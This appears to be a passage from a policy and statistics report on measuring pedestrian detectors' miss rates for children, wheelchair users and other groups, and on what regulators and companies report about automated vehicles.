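These formulas treat every box as a separate case. But a child who is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next. If each child appears in k boxes, the number of independent cases is roughly:

effective n = n / [ 1 + (k − 1)ρ ]

ρ is 0 if the detector's results on a child's boxes are unrelated to each other, and 1 if it always finds all of them or misses all of them. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 boxes around 25 children, 40 for each. With ρ at 0.5, those boxes give about as much information as 49 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a miss rate of 30% would then be about 25 points wide, instead of the 6 points it would be if all 1,000 boxes were independent.

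The problem is common in other fields too. Herlihy and colleagues used a speech dataset with 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers.

One way to account for similar frames and people walking together is to resample whole scenes. A program draws scenes at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original dataset, then recalculates the gap in detection performance between groups. It repeats this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval for the gap.

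Li and colleagues checked whether unequal group sizes caused the gap. They kept all 591 children and randomly reduced the adults to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their original number. Every detector still missed children significantly more often than adults, which shows that the imbalance did not create the gap. Because the same children were used each time, the check cannot show how much the result depends on those particular children.

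In the same check, CSP's miss rate for adults fell from 37.7% to 35.0% when only a fifth of the adults were used. This drop is larger than expected, at about four times the standard error for a random fifth if each person were detected or missed independently. It may be because the smaller sample had a different mix of images and CSP tends to find or miss people in the same image together.

### Testing many groups at once

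At a 5% significance level, one comparison in 20 will look significant when no real difference exists. Li and colleagues compared children with adults in 32 pairings of a detector and a dataset. With no true gap, they would expect 1.6 false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.95³² = 81%

Of the 32 differences, 30 were significant and all went in the same direction, so chance cannot explain them. The comparisons of women and men better illustrate the role of chance. In the two daytime datasets, one of 16 differences was significant, about what chance alone would produce. In the night-time EuroCity Persons images, seven of eight were significant, which is much harder to dismiss. However, all eight detectors searched the same images, so the seven results are not independent confirmations.

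The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 32 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0016. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it roughly doubles the number of people needed to detect a given gap. In a safety test, overlooking a real gap may be worse than investigating a false one.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the gaps that researchers declare real. For m tests, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, compare the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, and accept every gap up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012, with the rest above 0.05. Researchers would accept only the first gap under Bonferroni but all three under Benjamini–Hochberg.

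With hundreds of combinations of age, light and obstruction, testers also have to decide which to examine first. *meval* ranks each combination once by p-value and once by the size of its gap, then displays those with the best combined ranks. This is a sensible way to choose combinations to examine, but searching for the most extreme results tends to exaggerate them, so testers should measure the same groups again on new images before publishing the size of a gap.

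### Borrowing strength across small groups

Some groups will always be too small to measure well separately. Statistical models can improve the estimates by assuming that related groups have something in common. The simplest kind, called empirical Bayes, pulls each group's miss rate towards the average:

estimate = average + w × (group's rate − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is how much the true rates vary between groups, and σ is the sampling error of the group's measured rate. Suppose the average miss rate is 25% and τ is 10 points. A group of 20 people with a measured rate of 50% gets an estimate of 38%. A group of 500 with the same measured rate gets 49%, because its sampling error is much smaller.

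Herlihy and colleagues' method also uses the characteristics that groups share. To estimate the miss rate for hidden children at night, it would combine the separate effects of childhood, being hidden and darkness, then add a term for that exact combination. A penalty keeps each term at zero unless the data support it. The method returns each group's observed miss rate if there is no penalty, and the same average for every group if the penalty is very heavy.

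They tested the new method on hospital records from diabetes patients, using 73,988 admissions to supply the true rates. In a sample of 5,000, eight of the 32 groups had fewer than ten people. Empirical Bayes, an older form of shrinkage and the new method all came much closer to the true rates than calculating each group's rate separately did, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The new method's 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

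The researchers detected no differences between groups in the false negative rate, which is equivalent to a miss rate. They attributed this to their small samples rather than to equal rates across the groups.

Borrowing strength is risky when a small group really is unusual. If a detector missed all five wheelchair users in a test, the formula above would estimate its miss rate for them at 41%. Testers who use these models should report the raw count, five misses out of five, beside the estimate.

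### Which standard should a detector meet?

Once testers have reliable miss rates, someone has to decide what counts as acceptable. The usual criteria can favour opposite detectors. This table applies several to Li and colleagues' results for Faster RCNN, which missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, and MGAN, which missed 33.6% and 46.5%:

| Criterion | Faster RCNN | MGAN | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
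| Equal miss rates (smallest gap) | 20.8 points | 13.0 points | MGAN |
| Ratio of miss rates | 5.0 | 1.4 | MGAN |
| Ratio of detection rates, at least 0.8 | 0.78, fails | 0.81, passes | MGAN |
| Minimum standard: no group missed more than 30% of the time | Passes | Fails | Faster RCNN |
| Worst-group miss rate | 26.1% | 46.5% | Faster RCNN |

Faster RCNN detected more adults and more children than MGAN, but MGAN scores better on every criterion based on equality. The 0.8 limit comes from the four-fifths rule in US discrimination law, which compares how often different groups receive a favourable decision. MGAN is the only one of the eight detectors that would meet this limit, although it missed almost half of the children.

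A ratio limit can also give different results for miss rates and detection rates. A detector that misses 0.1% of adults and 0.5% of children misses children five times as often. But it detects 99.9% of adults and 99.5% of children, a ratio close enough to 1 to satisfy almost any limit.

A minimum standard can still allow a large gap between groups. If the limit on misses is 30%, a detector that misses 1% of adults and 29% of children passes. The worst-group score has no such cut-off, but developers can manipulate it. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) points out that a classifier can raise its worst group's detection rate by producing more false positives. A limit on misses therefore needs to be paired with a limit on false positives.

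### Equality by making one group worse off

Developers could make Faster RCNN's miss rates equal for adults and children by discarding 22% of its correct boxes around adults. The detector would then miss about 4,100 more adults in Li and colleagues' images and find no more children. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to treating equality as the sole aim.

Developers can unintentionally level down, narrowing the gap between groups by making performance worse. Zietlow and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs of celebrities and added a penalty for unequal detection rates between men and women. As they strengthened the penalty, the gap narrowed, but accuracy fell even for the worst-performing group.

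Zietlow and colleagues' explanation is that large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so a penalty calculated on those images has almost no gap between groups to correct. The gap appears only on new images, where a method can still narrow it by making the network worse for every group, with the biggest losses in the groups that had done best. They instead generated extra training images for whichever group did worst on images held back from training, and this improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups.

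*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes several replies to the objection. Strict egalitarians accept the result because they value equality in itself and so think the levelled-down world is better in at least that respect. Few people hold this view. Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can regret a gap without wanting to close it even when that would leave people much worse off. Others reject equality as the aim and give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, or want everyone to reach a decent minimum.

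A more practical defence is that levelling down can force improvement. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage, partly to hasten the extension of marriage rights to everyone. A developer could similarly withhold a model until it worked acceptably for every group. Driverless cars, for example, could be kept away from schools until they detected children well enough. Adults would lose a service for a time so that children would be safer.

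Taking a benefit from one group can also be fair when the benefit is scarce, as college places are. Detection is not scarce, because detecting an adult does not stop the car from detecting a child. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore argue for minimum rates that every group must reach.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that a rule that mentions a minimum can still allow levelling down if it requires only that equal shares of each group reach that minimum. Developers could comply by lowering the share in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a baseline for each group that its result may not fall below.

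For pedestrian detection, this suggests setting a maximum miss rate for every group and rejecting any update that makes a group's rate materially worse. Developers could then choose the version with the best worst-group score from those that meet both requirements. The report would still include the gap between groups to show where to look for improvements.

### Simulated and staged data

Recorded driving data will rarely include wheelchair users crossing unlit roads in the rain. A simulator can produce thousands of such scenes, and it can render the same street twice, changing only the pedestrian.

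Matched pairs make a test more precise. Suppose 400 scenes each appear once with an adult and once with a child. The detector misses only the child in 60 scenes, only the adult in 20 and both in 60. The miss rate is 30% for children and 20% for adults, a gap of 10 points with a margin of error of 4.3 points. With 400 unrelated adults and 400 unrelated children, the margin would be 6.0 points.

Researchers can also use a simulator to attribute false alarms to a group. Pathiraja and colleagues simulated one type of pedestrian at a time, so any difference in false alarms between runs had to come from the type of pedestrian or from small random variations in the traffic.

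They also ran into the limits of simulation. The Carla simulator had few pedestrians to choose from, and its cloudy weather darkened the sky but made the street brighter. A gap measured in such a simulation may not exist on real roads. Testers can check by simulating a comparison for which they already have real data, such as adults and children by day, and seeing whether the gaps match.

Generated data can also be useful outside simulators. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) used artificial records to estimate a model's performance on small combinations of groups in a census dataset. The estimates were closer to the truth than those from the real test data, which had fewer than 100 people in many combinations. However, census records are much easier to imitate than road scenes such as a child running between parked cars.

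Staged tests with dummies or volunteers use real sensors and real light, but they are slow and include only the situations that testers think of. Only dummies are acceptable in tests where the car might fail to stop.

### Labelling strangers

To compare groups in recorded driving, annotators have to judge from images which group each person belongs to. Li and colleagues' two annotators agreed less on gender than on age in two of the four datasets, with a kappa as low as 0.80. For gender, they could choose only "male" or "female". Annotators can also agree on a wrong label, for example if both assume that someone with long hair is a woman.

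Disability is even harder to label. Li and colleagues left it out because they could not identify it consistently from a car's camera. Many disabilities are invisible, and a person in a wheelchair may have any of a wide range of conditions. Annotators can avoid guessing by recording visible objects, such as a wheelchair, white cane or walking frame. These objects also change a person's outline, so they are more relevant to detection than a diagnosis is.

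The same approach works less well for skin tone and gender. Annotators can record how bright someone's visible skin is, or whether a coat hides their legs, and this may explain a detector's errors better than a demographic label would. But testing for discrimination requires some record of the groups that might be affected, so these annotations alone cannot show whether the detector misses women more often than men.

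The people in these images did not agree to be photographed or labelled. A label for apparent ethnicity or disability is sensitive when attached to a recognisable face at a known place and time, and European data-protection law gives extra protection to data on ethnic origin and health. Published labels could also help someone train software that sorts pedestrians by race or gender. Blurring faces reduces the risk but changes the detector's input.

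Testers can limit the harm by keeping labels separate from the images, restricting access to both and publishing only counts for each group. However, this makes the results harder for outsiders to check than results based on Li and colleagues' public labels. Using volunteers who describe themselves and consent to being filmed avoids most of these problems, but a few dozen are too few to measure a 5-point gap, even if each one crosses the road many times.

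## What do regulators and companies report, and what should a report contain?

None of the main laws, technical standards or consumer tests requires a company to publish how often its detector misses children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin. US regulators publish crash reports that identify pedestrians and cyclists. Euro NCAP, the European consumer-testing programme, publishes results from braking tests with child, cyclist and motorcyclist dummies. Waymo reports injury crashes by kind of road user, but not by age. A better report would show detection results, track-test results and crashes for each group in one table. An independent auditor could check it without revealing how the software works.

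| Rule or test | Results by kind of road user? | By age? | By skin tone? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Yes, for each crash | No | No | Yes, with some text withheld |
| US braking standard (FMVSS 127) | Pedestrians only | One test with a child dummy | No | No scores required |
| California permits | In collision reports | No | No | Collision reports only |
| Britain's annual fleet report | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Yes, once the law is in operation |
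| UN Regulation 185 | No set breakdown | No | No | Reports go to authorities |
| Euro NCAP | Yes | One child dummy | No | Yes |
| UL 4600, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | No |

### Crash reports in the United States

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the current version, described in NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved "a strike of a vulnerable road user". For driverless systems, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, and companies report less serious crashes monthly.

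The previous version covered any crash that "involved" a vulnerable road user and allowed only one day to report it. The new wording is narrower. When a cyclist falls while swerving to avoid the car, the five-day deadline now applies only if the crash meets another condition, such as a trip to hospital.

The reporting form records the most serious injury and what the vehicle hit, with separate entries for pedestrians and cyclists. It has no field for the injured person's age, skin tone or disability. NHTSA publishes the reports as data files, but companies can ask it to keep parts of them confidential. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the files alone.

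Adding an age band to each report would take little time. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year and estimates that each takes two hours. If the field took five minutes per report, it would add about 800 hours a year to the national total of 19,208 hours.

The agency does not plan to add anything. It received 14 comments on its request to extend the order for three years, many proposing changes, but decided in May 2026 to keep the order as it was. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the order's continuation but criticised the new version for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that under-report.

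### The US braking standard

FMVSS 127 is the federal standard that will require automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. In the pedestrian tests, the car must not touch the test dummy. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* sets a compliance date of 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers.

Most of the pedestrian tests use an adult dummy that crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, and several take place in the dark. Only one scenario uses the child dummy, which is about the size of a seven-year-old and runs out from behind parked cars in daylight. No test places a child on a dark road, and none includes a cyclist, a motorcyclist or a wheelchair user. A car could therefore meet the standard and still be poor at detecting all of these road users.

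Carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not have to publish the distance at which a car detected the dummy or how close the car came to hitting it. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that further regulatory action, litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when the rule would apply and in what form.

### California's permits

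California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) called them the most significant update since the state permitted driverless testing in 2018. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the rules set stricter permit and safety case requirements for every manufacturer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy a separate state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission.

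California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists wider collision reporting and a new requirement to report miles travelled. Together, these make it possible to calculate crash rates for companies that have never published their mileage. The collision reports show when a pedestrian or cyclist was hit, but the announced requirements do not include reporting detection results for any group of road users.

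The DMV can now limit a fleet's size, locations and speed, and the weather in which it drives. If it had figures showing that a company's cars were slow to detect children in the dark, it could lower their speed near playgrounds at night. Without such figures, it will probably have to wait for a collision or a complaint before acting.

### Britain's safety principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise self-driving vehicles in Great Britain and requires it to write a statement of safety principles for judging them. The Department for Transport published the draft in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Parliament must approve the final version, and the department expects the wider legal framework to be ready in the second half of 2027.

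Two of the ten draft principles concern fairness between road users. Principle 6 says vehicles should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 requires vehicles to interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, including children, older adults and disabled people.

This goes further than any of the US rules, but the wording of Principle 6 leaves a gap. Suppose driverless cars cut the risk to adult pedestrians by 80% and the risk to children by 10%. Neither group's risk has increased, so the cars would seem to comply, although they protect children far less well. The principle also calls for minimising risk to other road users, which a regulator could use to demand better, but it doesn't specify how low that risk must be.

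The department considered a numerical target but rejected it, mainly because early fleets would be too small to give statistically significant results, local crash data are unreliable, and crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. These are good arguments against a target for crashes, since establishing a crash rate for children takes so many miles of driving. They are much weaker against a target for detection, because a company can test its system on thousands of pedestrians before it carries any passengers.

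The government must also publish a report on the fleet's performance every year, but it has not yet decided what to include. According to the department's summary of responses to an earlier consultation, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), several respondents asked for incidents to be broken down by type of road user. Some also wanted the protected characteristics of those involved, such as age, race and disability. A few suggested measuring how well each vehicle detects and responds to different kinds of road user.

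Of the 59 respondents who answered a question on including a principle of equality and fairness, 85% were in favour and 10% against. Opponents argued that the draft UN rules already covered fairness, or that it had nothing to do with road safety. Respondents raised doubts about whether vehicles would recognise wheelchair users and people with guide dogs, but none of the 80 responses was recorded as coming from a disability group.

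### United Nations and European Union rules

In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved two similar texts, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One is a global technical regulation for a group of countries that includes the United States. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, as in Europe.

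Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

Neither text sets a maximum miss rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft technical regulation has only qualitative requirements, such as that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance". According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), regulators will rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its reports from the road than on pass-or-fail tests. An annex lists pedestrian and cyclist behaviours for the manufacturer to consider.

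A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its vehicle is safe around pedestrians, but it can choose the evidence. One manufacturer could submit separate miss rates for adults and children, while another could submit a single rate for all pedestrians. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, manufacturers must also report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities after vehicles go on sale.

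The details could still change. In October, the European Commission proposed more measurable definitions of the occurrences that manufacturers must report (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs also lists a guidance document, submitted in November, on the evidence that manufacturers should provide. Requesting results by age and type of road user in such guidance would bring them into safety cases without a new regulation.

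The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and they do not require anyone to publish results by age or skin tone either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could affect people's safety, but this duty does not apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle law. The Commission only has to take the duty into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

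For emergency braking, Europe uses UN Regulation 152, which tests cars in daylight with a child pedestrian dummy and a cyclist. The regulation may later include night tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible for it agreed at a meeting in Tokyo in November 2026 that night tests with pedestrians were a priority.

### Euro NCAP's dummies

Euro NCAP has tested braking for pedestrians since 2016, for cyclists since 2018 and for motorcyclists since 2023. For each car, it publishes a separate score for each group and the results for individual scenarios, so a buyer can find out whether a model brakes for a child who runs out from behind parked cars, or for an oncoming motorcycle when the car turns across its path.

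These are the most detailed public results by road user for cars on sale, but they cannot replace a miss rate. The tests use one dummy of each kind, on a dry track, in a few set positions that carmakers know in advance. The main child test also hides the dummy behind parked cars, so it has the same limitation as the AAA and IIHS tests. None of the tests varies skin tone or uses a wheelchair.

### What the technical standards require

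Engineers also work to voluntary standards, which companies cite in their safety cases. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A typical example is a detector that misses a child in a dark coat even though the camera is working perfectly. The standard requires developers to look for conditions in which the system performs inadequately, reduce the risk, and search for conditions they haven't thought of.

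ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this to machine learning. It covers how developers choose, label and check their data, including whether the data represent the conditions in which the car will drive. If a training set had almost no examples of children at night, a developer following the specification properly should notice.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an automated vehicle should contain. It lists many things to consider, including vulnerable road users. It requires an independent assessment but does not set a pass mark.

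All three let the developer decide which groups to measure and what miss rate is acceptable, and none requires it to publish the results. A company can truthfully say it follows them without disclosing how often its system fails to detect cyclists. Still, a developer that follows them well should already have much of the data a public report would need.

### What companies choose to publish

Waymo publishes more than any other operator, and outsiders can download its crash data and redo its comparison with human drivers using a different benchmark. But like other companies, it does not publish its detector's miss rates.

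Tesla has published the average distance its cars travel between crashes while driver assistance is on, but without separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists. Several other developers have issued safety reports that describe their testing but give few results.

Voluntary figures are biased because a company with poor results can withhold them. They also shape policy. For example, the Department for Transport cites Waymo's reductions in pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist injuries in its case for the British safety standard. It cautions that these figures come from a single operator and may not apply to others, but it had no comparable figures from the rest of the industry.

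### A model reporting table

The table below shows what one company's annual report could look like. All the numbers are invented. The cars drive at up to 50 km/h, and a person counts as missed if the system has not detected them by the time the car is 30 metres away.

| Group | Conditions | People checked | Missed (95% interval) | Distance at first detection: median / 95% found by | Dummy hit on closed course | Injury crashes / people passed |
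|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Day | 20,000 | 0.5% (0.4–0.6) | 90 m / 55 m | 0 of 20 | 3 / 400 million |
| Adults | Night | 6,000 | 1.2% (1.0–1.5) | 68 m / 42 m | 1 of 20 | 2 / 90 million |
| Adults in reflective clothing | Night | 150 | 4.0% (1.8–8.5) | 60 m / 32 m | 4 of 20 | Not recorded |
| Adults with lighter skin | Night, volunteers | 60 | 3.3% (0.9–11.4) | 66 m / 38 m | Not tested | Not recorded |
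| Adults with darker skin | Night, volunteers | 60 | 1.7% (0.3–8.9) | 65 m / 40 m | Not tested | Not recorded |
| Children | Day | 900 | 2.0% (1.3–3.1) | 62 m / 38 m | 1 of 20 | 1 / 20 million |
| Children | Night | 60 | 5.0% (1.7–13.7) | 44 m / 31 m | 3 of 20 | 0 / 1.5 million |
| Wheelchair users | Day and night | 25 | 0% (0–13.3) | 58 m / 34 m | 1 of 20 | 0 / 0.5 million |
| Cyclists | Day | 3,000 | 0.8% (0.5–1.2) | 80 m / 45 m | 0 of 20 | 2 / 60 million |

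A full report would add rows for motorcyclists, e-scooter riders, rain and partly hidden people.

**Conditions** include the light and whether the people were volunteers in a staged test, as they were in the skin-tone rows. The report should also give the software version, since an update can change every figure in the row.

**People checked** counts each person once, not once per frame, and shows which rows rest on few people, such as the 25 wheelchair users.

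**Missed** is measured at a fixed distance, with all the car's sensors together and the confidence threshold it uses on the road. Without the fixed distance, a system that detects everyone eventually, but some of them only from 10 metres away, would have a miss rate of zero.

**Distance at first detection** shows how much time the car has to react. The median shows typical performance, and the second figure covers all but the latest 5% of detections, which are the most likely to end in a collision. At night, the system detects 95% of children from at least 31 metres away. That is enough to stop from 50 km/h, which takes about 21 metres with a half-second delay and firm braking, but not from 65 km/h, which takes 32 metres. A regulator could use this column to set speed limits for the cars where children are about.

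**Closed-course results** come from running each kind of dummy through the same scenario in the same light. If a vehicle hits a child dummy in 3 of 20 runs and an adult dummy in 1 of 20, the difference could easily be chance, so the company should run more tests.

**Injury crashes** appear beside the number of people the cars passed, which measures exposure. The daytime rows give one crash per 20 million children and one per 133 million adults. The difference could be due to chance, because a single crash in 20 million is consistent with a true rate anywhere between one in 3.6 million and one in 790 million.

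To avoid leaving out people the system never detected, annotators could count everyone in a random sample of recordings and scale up the result.

### Objections to publishing

Companies worry that rivals could learn from their results. A table of detection distances gives a rough idea of how good the sensors and software are, but not of how they work. Euro NCAP already publishes how well carmakers' braking systems perform without revealing their designs. The case for confidentiality is stronger for test images and detailed maps of failures, which the model table does not include.

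People can misread small numbers. In the British consultation, a couple of industry respondents argued that data without context could mislead the public, so the government should combine and anonymise companies' figures. But that would hide which company has a problem, and combining figures for different kinds of road user would hide any difference in error rates between them. It would be better to set the reporting format in advance and give counts instead of percentages for small groups, because "three of 60 children" is harder to misquote than "5%".

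Respondents also wanted reports to show when an automated vehicle was not at fault in a collision. That is fair, as long as the reports still count the crash. A child who runs into the road may be legally to blame, but a car that detected the child a second late could still have performed better.

Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing crash data than to publishing detection data. A child injured in a small town is easy to identify, so crash reports should use broad age bands and national totals. The detection columns contain only totals for each group, so nobody can be identified from them.

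The hardest objection to answer is that these measures may not predict crashes. Industry respondents in Britain called near-miss counts neither useful nor practical for judging automated driving. Nobody has yet shown publicly that operators with lower miss rates injure fewer people. Detection distance probably has a more direct link to injuries. But testing how well any of these measures predicts injuries requires comparing several operators that report in the same format, which is impossible if the figures are kept secret.

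#### Independent audit

An auditor could settle part of the argument over secrecy. The company would hand over its recordings and the software version in use. The auditor would draw a random sample of the recordings, have its own annotators label the people in them, run the software on the same sample and publish only the table. It would keep the test scenes secret so that developers could not train on them, and repeat the test after any major update.

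UL 4600 already requires independent assessment, and the UN rules include audits of a manufacturer's safety management. Several British respondents wanted independent checks on companies' data, and RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, called for transparency "at every stage". But an audit of safety management does not measure how often a company's cars fail to detect children, and the public learns nothing from an audit if the auditor never publishes the results.

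A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, so a regulator should appoint the auditor. The company could also withhold unfavorable recordings from the auditor. Checking the recordings against the fleet's mileage and reported crashes would make this harder.
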